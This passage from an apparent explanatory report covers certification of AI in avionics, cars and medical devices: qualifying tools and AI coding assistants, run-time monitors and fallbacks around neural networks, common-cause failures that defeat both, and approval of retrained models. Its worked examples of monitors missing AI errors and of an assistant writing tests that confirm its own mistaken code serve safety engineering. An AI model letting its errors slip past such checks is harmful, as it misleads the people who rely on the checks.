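Suppose a compiler has a fault that drops the camera from the emergency-brake rule "A and (B or C)", where A means the system is on, B that the radar reports an obstacle and C that the camera does. If engineers run their tests on the compiled program in the car's computer, the test in which only the camera reports an obstacle will fail and expose the fault. If they run the tests only on a desktop computer with another compiler, they will miss the fault and it will go into the car. *Rule A1-2-1 (required, toolchain, non-automated)*, from a set of C++ guidelines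 for cars, suggests raising the chance of detection by measuring MC/DC on the compiled assembly code or by using different compilers. Either step may lower the compiler's level.

For TCL2 and TCL3, itemis' *Tool qualification* lists four methods: citing successful past use, assessing how the supplier developed the tool, testing the tool itself, or developing it under a safety standard. A supplier can do much of this work once for many customers. In June 2026, Elektroniknet's *Wenn Open Source auf den Standard DO-178C trifft* reported that Parasoft's test software now included a version of GoogleTest, a free test framework, certified by the assessor TÜV SÜD.

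### Training frameworks

A training framework such as PyTorch produces parameters that go into the product, so it falls under criterion 1. If nobody verified the trained model, a framework for Level A software would need qualification at TQL-1, which is hardly feasible for PyTorch's large and fast-changing code. EASA's rule on training environments avoids this problem, since applicants who claim no credit for the framework don't have to qualify it.

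Applicants verify the resulting model instead. Besides evaluation on the test set, EASA expects them to check whether the model meets each requirement and remains stable when noise disturbs the input. Robustness tests cover conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the operational design domain, and inputs chosen to fool the model. Applicants who run the complete verification on the aircraft's own type of computer don't have to analyse how that computer differs from the one used for training.

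EASA also asks for evidence that training is reproducible and stable under small changes in the training data. Testing a model is less conclusive than reviewing code. For example, a framework fault that slightly impairs training on dark images would look just like a shortage of dark images in the data, and testing would reveal either problem only if the test set had enough dark images.

By the same reasoning, the program that counts the model's errors deserves more attention than the framework that trained it. Suppose this program skips 200 of 10,000 test images because it cannot open them, and the model would have missed the aircraft in all 200. If the model misses 100 aircraft in the other images, the program reports a miss rate of 1% when the true rate is 3%. The program could fail to detect an error, so the team should either check its counts independently or qualify the program.

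### Coding assistants

EASA applied the established rule to AI tools in its September 2026 paper for the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output for a safety-related activity without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

Qualifying a language model as a code generator looks close to impossible at the stricter levels. The tool's developer would have to trace its design to requirements, and a language model's weights have no such traces. Providers also replace their models often, and the FAA expects an impact analysis whenever a qualified tool or its environment changes.

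The practical course is to treat an AI coding assistant like a human programmer. Nobody qualifies human programmers. Instead, DO-178C requires reviews and tests to catch their mistakes, and AI-written code can go through the same process. For example, avionics developers must define and follow a coding standard. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) had five AI systems, including ChatGPT and Gemini, write code for a checksum, a number that shows whether data changed in transmission. It then checked the code against MISRA C++, a set of rules for critical software, using a conventional analysis tool that works the same way whoever wrote the code.

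A model that replaces the human code reviewer could miss an error, so it falls under criterion 3. If the team also drops some tests because the model approved the code, criterion 2 applies. TQL-5 would not require anyone to explain the model's weights, but the developer would still need a clear requirement for the tool, such as reporting every array access that could go out of bounds. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a language model always meets such a requirement.

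### Is the checking good enough?

The rule works only if the verification is real, and AI makes that harder in several ways, including through the volume of code it produces. A reviewer who examines 150 lines an hour would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to review the 30,000 lines that an assistant might write in an afternoon. *The AI coding boom is creating security headaches for organizations* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes this imbalance in ordinary software, where about a third of security chiefs still rely on manual review before launch. A certified project cannot skip the review, so faster coding may save little. If writing code accounts for a tenth of a project's cost, even free code would save only 10%.

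Reviewers also tend to trust automated systems too much. Tan cites research showing that this automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training alone does not prevent it. Tan also cites a study in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was correct. An assistant that explains its code fluently could therefore make a reviewer less careful.

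Another weakness arises when the same model writes both the code and its tests. Suppose an assistant misreads the brake requirement and writes "(A and B) or C", the misplaced brackets that a set of tests with full MC/DC can miss. A test with the system off and a camera report could reveal the error, but the assistant may write that test to expect braking, in which case the test report will show complete coverage and no failures.

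Using a second model to check the first model's code helps less than it seems to. Suppose the first model makes an error in one function in 100, and the second misses one error in 20. If their mistakes are independent, an error survives in one function in 2,000. If the second model instead misses half of the errors because it misunderstands the requirement in the same way, an error survives in one function in 200. Research that Tan cites suggests that this problem gets worse as models improve, because larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when they come from different companies.

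Pothon rejects a similar argument about conventional tools in aviation, that using two dissimilar tools is generally an alternative to qualification. The second tool changes the development process, and the developer still has to determine whether each tool needs qualification and at what level.

### Proof as an independent check

The best reply to these objections is to check the code with methods that do not share the model's weaknesses. People can write tests from the requirements without seeing the code, and a conventional tool can measure coverage. For some properties, a proof tool can cover every possible input, and its result does not depend on how persuasive the code looks. Proofs also reduce review work, since engineers can concentrate on what the proofs leave out.

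This approach is useful for conventional generators too. Copilot, a language for describing run-time monitors (unrelated to Microsoft's assistant), has a generator that writes C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) cites bug reports in which that generator produced invalid C or code that read beyond the end of a buffer. Copilot's developers responded with a verifier that compares each generated program with the original description, so they don't have to trust the generator.

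The proof tool then needs qualification, because it could miss an error. NASA notes that formal-methods tools have rarely been qualified. Between 2014 and 2016 it paid the avionics company Rockwell Collins to study the problem. The study included a simulated qualification of Kind 2, a program that checks whether a design can ever violate a stated property. Wagner and Cofer also investigated a way to reduce the work. The large proof tool outputs its proof as a certificate, a small separate checker verifies the certificate, and the developer qualifies only the checker. An AI system could in principle supply the proof as well as the code, since a sound checker would reject a wrong proof.

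No checker can determine whether engineers have stated the right property. If they formalise the brake requirement as "(A and B) or C", a proof tool will correctly confirm that the faulty code satisfies it. Tan therefore holds that translating a written requirement into a formal one needs its own evidence, and stresses that an engineer's approval of the formal version does not prove that it is faithful to the written one.

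### The wing-spar study

Tan tried out this division of labour in October 2026 on the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. He split the work into 17 units and decided in advance what AI could do in each.

| Role of AI | Units |
|---|---|
| AI produces the result, and fixed checks decide whether to accept it | 1 |
| AI contributes a draft or design, and an engineer accepts or rejects it | 4 |
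| AI advises, and an engineer decides | 6 |
| No AI, only established engineering software | 6 |

In the first of these roles, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generates the spar's geometry, without access to the checking software or to an engineer's reference design. The checks measured outlines, holes, stiffeners and areas against fixed tolerances. Tan had already tested the checks on 32 cases, including deliberately damaged versions of the reference design, and every result was as expected. The AI-written program passed all 23 checks on the first of three allowed attempts. If it had failed all three, an engineer's program would have had to pass the same checks.

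Conventional software then calculated the stresses by dividing the spar into small elements. Engineers repeat such a calculation with smaller elements to check that the result stops changing significantly. Tan's rule allowed a change of at most 5% between the medium and fine divisions. In the flange, the flat outer part of the beam, the stress rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, a change of 25.9%. Even the higher figure was only 53% of the stress at which the metal would yield, so an engineer who checked only that limit might have passed it. The evaluation program referred all four stress criteria to an engineer. It passed the buckling criteria because those results changed little between divisions and were well within the limit.

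The unsettled stress appeared at the tip of the spar, where the load enters, and had nothing to do with AI. The rule allowed for a similar peak only at the root. After seeing the result, Tan left the rule unchanged, recorded the gap and proposed fixing it in a new version before any future run. The study is useful mainly as an example of this discipline, which stops people from accepting a good-looking number in place of missing evidence.

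Tan's single success is almost no evidence of how often AI-written designs are good enough. At 95% confidence, one success in one trial rules out only a failure rate above 95%. Tan also made the engineering judgements himself, had no manual project for comparison, and does not claim certification or time savings. A spar is also a favourable case, because engineers can specify its shape in numbers before anyone designs it.

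### What regulators and suppliers accept in 2026

In its statement on tools, EASA sets out a principle but does not specify which checks amount to full and independent verification of AI-written code. More detail may follow, since Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as a line of work for 2024 to 2027. General industry is also working on this. According to ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety applications, the draft of ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

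Suppliers are more confident. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, a company post of 26 November 2026, promotes GNAT Foundry, which combines AI-written code with requirements traceability and formal proof in the SPARK programming language. AdaCore claims that the product "proves every line", but the significance of that claim depends on which properties are proved. SPARK's tools can show that a program never divides by zero, for instance, but they can show that it brakes at the right time only if someone has formally specified when it should brake.

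*Agentic AI Workflows* (Electronic Design, 2026), written by an author from the tool supplier TASKING, claims that AI agents under human supervision can speed up the verification of car software without compromising its certification. *Programming Safety and Security in the Age of AI* (Electronic Design, 2026), a podcast with the operating-system supplier Green Hills Software, takes the more cautious view that AI can help, but safe and secure software requires much more.

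These companies sell the tools or services they recommend, and their claims do not bind an assessor. But their proposals fit the existing rule, since they add proof or human supervision instead of relying on trust in the model. A developer who wants to use AI-written code in a certified product can therefore start under the current standards. The developer should first agree with the assessor on who or what will check the code and which checking tools need qualification.

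## Certifying the monitor and the fallback instead of the model

Engineers can review AI-written code before it goes into a product, but a trained model contains little they can review. They can still use run-time assurance, which means checking what the model does while it operates and overriding it when it becomes dangerous. The monitor that checks the model and the fallback that takes over from it then need the strongest evidence. The model needs less, and one aviation standard requires none of the usual evidence for it.

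### The Simplex architecture

Most run-time assurance follows the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. A baseline controller does the job less well, but engineers have verified that it is safe. A decision module monitors the system and switches between the two. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the architecture to papers from 1998 and 2001. The 2001 paper proposed using "simplicity to control complexity". According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant for testing complex new controllers safely on critical equipment.

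*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state of the system, such as its position and speed, as admissible if it satisfies every safety limit. A state is recoverable if the baseline controller, taking over at that moment, can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. A car heading toward a wall one metre away at 100 km/h is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the car can't brake in time. The safe region therefore consists of the recoverable states, and the decision module has to switch to the baseline controller before the system leaves that region.

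*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) uses the example of a rover whose baseline controller brakes as hard as it can. At speed v and deceleration a, the rover stops within v²/(2a). A rover moving at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² stops in 10 metres, so its state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is further away. But the decision module only checks at intervals, say every 0.1 seconds, and between checks the advanced controller could accelerate the rover at up to 3 m/s².

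1. Before the next check, the rover can travel at most 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² ≈ 1.0 metres.
2. Its speed can then be 10.3 metres per second, from which it needs 10.6 metres to stop.
3. The decision module must therefore switch to braking if an obstacle is within about 11.6 metres.

This switching condition is simple enough to prove correct, but the proof assumes stationary obstacles, an accurate distance measurement and dry ground. On ice, with a deceleration of 1 m/s², the rover would need 50 metres to stop. The guarantee also requires the decision module and the baseline controller to run correctly in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, so it fails if the whole computer crashes.

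### The aviation standard

ASTM, a US standards organisation, published the first edition of its run-time assurance standard, F3269, in 2017. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The committee had unmanned aircraft in mind but expects the method to suit some crewed ones.

| Part | What it does | Assured? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Runs the system in normal operation | No |
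| Input manager | Checks incoming data for errors and consistency | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Compares the behaviour of the aircraft or the complex function with a trigger threshold | Yes |
| Switch | Passes on the output that the monitor selects | Yes |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state after a switch | Yes |

The trigger threshold comes from predefined bounds that the aircraft must never cross. If it crosses one, the run-time assurance system has failed, whatever the complex function did. The designer also has to establish that every condition in which the complex function will operate is covered by a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that works. If a drone's AI can fly at night but its recovery function needs daylight, the designer must build another recovery function that works at night or forbid night flights.

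Nagarajan and colleagues, who include staff of the FAA and Boeing, explain that the monitor, switch and recovery function need the same assurance level that the monitored function would have needed. If an error in that function could be catastrophic, all three have to meet Level A. They also warn against treating the method as a way to certify a complex controller, because it makes the operation safe but leaves the controller uncertified.

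*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter rule from current aviation practice. Even with a monitor and backup at Level A, the AI function must reach at least Level C, and the designer may take this reduction only once in the design. The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the AI in all operating conditions, and no AI failure may disable the monitor. Isolating the AI from the monitor might meet that last requirement, but Fenn and colleagues find it unclear whether AI functions can reach Level C or whether a monitor can detect all their failures.

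The Level C minimum happens to match the maximum in ED-324, the draft aviation standard for trained components. In principle, an applicant could develop a network to Level C under ED-324 and use it in a Level A function with a Level A monitor, if the monitor detects the network's failures.

### Dividing a safety goal in a car

Carmakers can divide a safety goal between independent elements, a method that ISO 26262 calls ASIL decomposition. They can meet an ASIL D requirement with two elements at ASIL B, with one at ASIL C and one at ASIL A, or with one at ASIL D and one under ordinary quality management. The last option resembles Simplex, with the monitor at ASIL D and the network at no ASIL. In every case, the carmaker has to show that the elements are sufficiently independent.

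Suppose a network requests emergency braking, and the safety goal is that the car must not brake hard without cause. A conventional limiter developed to ASIL D could allow the network to reduce the car's speed by at most 30 km/h, if engineers have shown that drivers behind can cope with that. The limiter only has to measure the car's own speed, so engineers can specify and test it completely. But it cuts braking short in a real emergency, and it doesn't help when the network misses a pedestrian.

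### When one cause defeats both

Suppose an AI makes a dangerous error once in 100 hours, and its monitor misses one error in 100,000. If the two fail independently, the hazard rate is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is low enough for a Level B function. Now suppose that 1% of the AI's errors are common-cause failures, meaning that whatever caused the error, such as glare in a shared camera, also prevents the monitor from detecting it.

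1. The shared errors contribute 10⁻² × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ per hour.
2. The other errors contribute 10⁻² × 0.99 × 10⁻⁵, or about 10⁻⁷ per hour.
3. The total is about 10⁻⁴ per hour, a thousand times the original figure.

A better monitor would hardly reduce the remaining risk, because nearly all of it comes from errors the monitor can't detect. The safety argument depends much more on the monitor's independence from the model than on how well it performs otherwise.

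Independence is also very hard to demonstrate by testing. Under the zero-failure rule, the monitor must catch about 300,000 of the AI's errors in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100,000. If the AI makes one error per 100 hours, this would take 30 million hours, as long as testing the whole system directly against a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The architecture therefore saves testing only if the evidence for the monitor comes from another source, such as a proof. Engineers could also inject 300,000 errors in a simulator, but this would test the monitor only on the kinds of errors that people had anticipated.

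Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that engineers cannot validate the assumption that failures are independent. In 1986, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Designers can at least remove the causes they know about. Fenn and colleagues describe one that is easy to introduce by accident. AI software usually cleans and rescales its inputs before they reach the model, and designers may give the monitor the same cleaned data. A fault in the cleaning code could then mislead both the model and the monitor, so that code would need the monitor's assurance level unless the monitor has its own route to the raw data.

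### The case for compensating by architecture

Bloomfield and Rushby still think this is the right approach. Engineers are traditionally required to understand how a critical component works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore argue that designers should trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, some of them conventional software with strong assurance. If one guard fails, another should still prevent an accident.

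In a later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) complain that attention tends to move from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" as AI takes over more of a system. They think it should move toward safe use instead. Where a guard has to use AI itself, they want the guard to differ from the system it monitors and to be demonstrably more reliable.

This last condition is hard to meet. Designers can meet it most easily when the guard's job is simpler than the AI's, and how much simpler it is depends on the application.

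### Fences and mountains

A geofence, a boundary that a drone must not cross, is about the easiest case. The monitor needs only the boundary's coordinates and the drone's position and velocity, regardless of why the AI is flying towards the boundary. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop, so the monitor takes over slightly more than 50 metres from the boundary, and the fallback makes the drone stop and hover or land.

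The AI and the monitor can still share a weakness. If both use the same satellite receiver and its position is off by 200 metres, the drone can cross the fence without the monitor detecting it. A second, different source of position data reduces this risk.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance does something similar in three dimensions. US F-16 fighters have carried such a system since 2014, and it has saved several pilots who had lost consciousness or become disoriented. The unassured component is the human pilot, which ASTM's standard explicitly allows. The monitor compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, the fallback rolls the wings level and pulls up.

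Suppose the aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second. It loses 125 metres in the second it takes to roll level, and about 210 more in a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. The system must therefore act at least 335 metres above the ground. Acting at 1,000 metres would leave more margin, but fighter pilots often fly lower than that on purpose and would soon turn off a system that kept taking the controls.

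The requirements in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) reflect this concern, and some of them fall under the headings "do no harm" and "do not interfere". The system must not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, the pilot must be able to interrupt it or turn it off, and the terrain data must be accurate enough to avoid nuisance activations. Mountains also don't move, so the system can rely on a stored map of them.

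### A pedestrian

Pedestrians are not on any map, so a monitor that protects them has to detect them. That means certifying a perception model, which run-time assurance was supposed to avoid.

The monitor could have an easier task than the network. For example, it could use laser measurements to check whether anything solid is in the car's path, without recognising what it is. Conventional software can do much of this. But such a monitor may brake for a drifting plastic bag, and it will not react to a child on the pavement who is about to run into the road.

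Another option is to monitor the conditions instead of the pedestrian. Fenn and colleagues describe a separate sensor that detects conditions in which the network is known to perform badly, such as low light, and then hands control to the fallback. This covers weaknesses that engineers have already found. To detect unfamiliar images, other monitors estimate how much an input differs from the training data, but many of these are trained models too. They may also pass an ordinary-looking image that the network misreads.

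The network's own confidence is no substitute for a monitor. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) points out that a model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never seen. The point is fair, although the paper comes from a company that sells an alternative to relying on such models.

Fenn and colleagues also discuss a method that enlarges the box a network draws around each detected object. Its inventors proved how large the box must be to contain the whole object, given how accurate the boxes were in training. The method doesn't help if the network misses a pedestrian completely, because there is no box to enlarge.

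The same difficulty affects monitors that check rules about objects. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose turning camera images into an explicit description of the scene, which conventional software can use to check the car's plans. They acknowledge that perception errors carry over into this description. Even a verified rule to brake for any pedestrian within 20 metres will not make the car brake for a pedestrian missing from the description.

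A perception monitor can still catch many errors, especially if it uses a different kind of sensor. But the manufacturer then has two imperfect perception systems and must estimate how often they fail together, which the arithmetic shows is the hardest number to obtain.

### An answer in words

It is hard even to define the safe region for a medical or legal answer. A conventional program can check parts of the answer, for example by rejecting any recommendation of more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day for an adult, or by confirming that a cited court case exists. But it can't determine whether the case supports the argument, or whether a patient with chest pain can wait until Monday. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that correctness in such open-ended work is not easy to specify or check.

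The system also has no fallback as dependable as braking. It could refuse to answer or refer the user to a professional, which is sensible for many questions, but referring a patient with a heart attack to next week's clinic is as dangerous as a wrong diagnosis. A second language model could check the first, but the two may well make the same errors, and the fraction they share could be much larger than the 1% in the example.

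Ferrando (2025) is more hopeful in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, which proposes layers of checks, from filters for forbidden words to rules for a particular field and predictions of unsafe output. He accepts that certification frameworks would first have to recognise evidence gathered while a system runs. These checks seem most useful where the output leads to a limited set of actions, such as commands to a robot, because engineers can write rules about those actions.

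### False alarms and lost performance

A monitor that intervenes too often can make a system useless or dangerous. Suppose an AI makes one real error every 100 hours, and a monitor checks it ten times a second with a false alarm in one check in 100,000. In 100 hours, the monitor makes 3.6 million checks and raises about 36 false alarms. If the fallback is hard braking on a motorway, the 36 unnecessary stops may be more dangerous than the one error.

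Developers who try to avoid false alarms can weaken the protection too far. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. To avoid false alarms, Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to an emergency. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own computer was driving.

If the monitor returns control to the AI as soon as the system is safe, the AI may immediately cause another alarm, and control will jump back and forth, which engineers call chattering. They can prevent it by requiring a larger safety margin for switching back than for switching away, but the fallback then stays in control for longer. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) instead proposes blending the two controllers' outputs to avoid sudden transitions. But *Context-dependent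 Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that such blends are difficult to certify formally. A blend of a safe command and an unsafe one is not necessarily safe, and even a blend of two safe commands can be unsafe. For example, if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, averaging their commands can steer the vehicle into the tree.

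Performance also suffers when engineers can't calculate the safe region exactly and have to use a smaller one they are sure of. The rover could stay safe on any surface by always assuming ice, but at 10 metres per second it would have to keep more than 50 metres from every obstacle, which would make it useless indoors. Calculating the region more exactly during operation recovers some of the lost performance but takes computing time that a small vehicle may not have.

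Finally, the fallback has to be good enough for as long as it is in control. A car can often stop at the roadside, although stopping in a tunnel has its own risks. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback must be able to reach a runway and land. A manufacturer that has certified such a fallback then has to show that the AI adds enough to justify including it.

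## Approving systems that change after release

The evidence for a model, a monitor or a fallback applies only to the version an assessor examined. AI companies retrain their products often, and conditions in hospitals and on roads change even when the product doesn't. If an authority required no new evidence after these changes, its certificate would soon describe a version no longer in use. But companies would put off improvements, including safety fixes, if they had to submit all the evidence again after every change.

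| What changes | Example | What the developer has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The parameters | A company retrains an X-ray model on new images | Whether the model still does well on everything it handled before |
| The runtime or hardware | A supplier replaces the chip | Whether the outputs are still within tolerance and on time |
| The use | A hospital runs a model for adults on children | Whether the old evidence has any bearing on the new patients |
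| The world | Scanners or patients change while the model stays frozen | Whether the test data still resemble the inputs in service |

A developer knows when it has retrained a model or replaced a chip, but it may not know that a hospital has started using the product on children. Changes in the world can go unnoticed for years.

### Why retraining is hard to contain

Engineers who want to modify approved software begin with a change-impact analysis to determine what the change could affect and therefore which evidence they have to produce again. Suppose a carmaker changes the number of radar reports needed for emergency braking from two to three. The engineers use traceability links to find the code and tests for that requirement. They then look for indirect effects. For example, other functions may read the same variable, or the code may take longer to run. If the lane-keeping software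 shares no data, memory or processor time with the braking code, its evidence remains valid.

This saves work only because conventional software has internal boundaries, and a neural network has few. For example, a model that only multiplies its input by a weight of 2 gives 6 for an input of 3. If the right answer is 9, retraining on that example raises the weight to 3. This also changes the output for an input of 10 from 20 to 30, although the new data didn't include that input. In a lookup table, only the entry for 3 would have changed.

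Larger networks have more freedom to fit new examples without changing their other answers, and a developer can limit the side effects of retraining by mixing old examples into the new training data. But nobody can list in advance which inputs will get a different answer, and an average score doesn't reveal them. Suppose the old model misreads 500 of 10,000 test images and the retrained one misreads 400. Retraining may have corrected 100 errors and introduced none, or it may have corrected 400 and introduced 300. The developer can find out by running both versions on the same images and examining every disagreement. So change-impact analysis for a retrained model mostly means repeating the verification.

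A new runtime or chip is easier to handle because the parameters stay the same, so engineers can compare the outputs before and after the change. EASA still expects an impact analysis whenever the platform changes, and Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the earlier certification does not carry over automatically.

### Learned and learning systems

The FAA's initial approvals will cover only what it calls "learned" models, which a company can retrain in its laboratory, test and submit as new versions. They will exclude "learning" systems, which change themselves in service before any engineer examines the result.

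The caution is easy to justify. Under the zero-failure rule, a model that updated itself every night would have to get about 30,000 new, correctly labelled cases right each night to show that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If each aircraft learned from its own flights, a fleet of 100 would soon contain 100 different models, and a good record for one would be weak evidence about the others. Zheng and colleagues propose versioned specifications that change with the model, its training data and its operating domain, but they list certification over a system's whole life as an open research problem.

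### Software updates in cars

Carmakers already send updates to vehicles on the road. In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, which took effect in January 2021, an authority first assesses the manufacturer's system for managing updates. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years. The European Union has required compliance for all new cars since July 2024, but the United States does not apply the regulation.

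The manufacturer has to determine whether each update affects a system covered by the vehicle's type approval, such as the brakes. If the update changes what the authority approved, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing it. An identification number shows which approved software a car is running. If an installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or go into a safe state.

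These rules stop a carmaker from altering approved brakes without notice, but they don't provide a way to show that a retrained pedestrian detector is at least as good as the old one. The manufacturer has to find another way to produce that evidence.

### A frozen model in a changing world

A model can get worse even if no one updates it, because the inputs change or the right answers for the same inputs change. Engineers call this drift. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) lists shifts in patient populations, clinical practice and measurement conditions as causes.

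Even a change in how common a disease is can make a model's alarms less reliable. Suppose a model detects 90% of patients with a disease and raises a false alarm for 5% of those without it. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 are ill, it raises 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so two alarms in three are correct. If the hospital starts screening healthier people and only 10 in 1,000 are ill, the model raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in six is then correct, and doctors may start to ignore the alarms.

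In spring 2020, the number of daily alerts rose by 43% at 24 US hospitals that used the same model to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The number of patients fell by 35% over the same period. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because Covid patients were very ill, but nobody had tested the model on such patients.

Drift is hard to detect because somebody has to establish the right answers to check the model against. If a hospital sees 100 confirmed cases a year and a model normally misses 3% of them, the hospital expects three misses, or six if the true miss rate doubles. But an unchanged model would also miss six or more in about one year in twelve by chance. A manufacturer that pools data from many hospitals can notice a general decline sooner, though a problem at one site may not show up in the pooled figure.

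The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that diagnoses disease. *From Bench to Bedside* describes the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, which covers plans for monitoring drift after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA asked in September 2025 for comments on how to measure these devices' performance in use, and Congress has told the agency to report whether it needs more legal powers to do so.

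### Similar to an earlier device

Medicine is the best place to see how an authority handles such changes, because the FDA has authorised many AI products. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the FDA's list had 1,614 AI devices in September 2026. None of them uses generative AI. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counts ten authorisations in the ten years after 1995 and 253 in 2024.

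The FDA "cleared" most of the devices, which is a different finding from "approved", the word in Mesko's title. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, calculates that 1,553 of the 1,614 (96%) came through the 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, based on its intended use, technology and performance test results. Another 40 used the De Novo procedure, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Only 21 went through premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices, which requires clinical evidence from the manufacturer.

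The Congressional Research Service explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally requires a new submission. A company that retrained its model every three months might therefore have to make four submissions a year, and many companies would not retrain at all.

### Changes agreed in advance

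In 2019 the FDA proposed a way around this, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, along with the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which remain in the August 2025 edition:

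- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a small number of specific changes. It gives the expected frequency of updates, and states whether people or software will carry them out and whether every site will get the same version.
- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and inform users. It fixes the pass marks beforehand.
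- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together.

The tests must compare a new version with both the original device and the most recent version, because small losses add up. If each update were allowed to be 2 percentage points worse than the last, a model that started at 90% could fall to 80% after five updates and still pass every time.

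If a new version fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release that version. It may repeat the tests if the cause was unrelated to the plan. The FDA will also consider plans in which software updates itself, so in principle a "learning" system could be authorised as a medical device before aviation regulators accept one.

### Retraining for a new X-ray machine

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's queue. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model and extend it to new X-ray machines. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so the ones below are invented.

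The original model has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of misplaced tubes. On a new machine with sharper images, its sensitivity falls to 80%. The plan requires the retrained model to have a sensitivity above 85%, at 95% confidence, on the new machine and on the old ones. The lower confidence limit is approximately p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of misplaced tubes in the test.

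| Test of the retrained model | Tubes flagged | Sensitivity | Lower limit | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New machine | 360 of 400 | 90% | 87.5% | Yes |
| Old machines | 344 of 400 | 86% | 83.1% | No |

The model now does better on images from the new machine but worse on images from the old ones, so the manufacturer can't release it. The manufacturer could retrain it with more of the old images and test the new version on fresh images. Suppose that version flags 356 of 400 tubes on each type of machine. The lower limit for each type is then 86.4%, which passes. The manufacturer would also have to check false alarms, update the label and tell the users.

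The size of the test matters as much as the score. In a test with only 50 misplaced tubes, a model that flagged 45 would also have a sensitivity of 90%, but its lower confidence limit would be 83%. If 2% of tubes are misplaced, collecting 400 misplaced tubes takes 20,000 X-rays. The FDA recommends that these X-rays generally come from several hospitals that did not supply training data.

If the manufacturer uses the same images to train the model to recognise a collapsed lung, it needs a new submission, even if the model does this equally well, because the plan didn't mention it. The manufacturer also needs a new submission for a version that patients use at home, or for a retraining in which it had to change how it determines the right answers. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling what US law calls an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, which the authorities can seize.

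At least one company has used such a plan for a substantial update to its software, Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the retrained version had to meet the original statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly rules out). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and results for subgroups of patients could not fall more than a set margin below the earlier results.

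Few manufacturers have adopted these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share for 2024, 28 of 168 devices. FDA Law Blog counts 253 authorisations that year, so the smaller sample may explain part of the gap. One likely reason for the low uptake is that a plan covers only changes the company can foresee when it applies, and companies often don't know what their next model will look like.

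### How well the devices were tested

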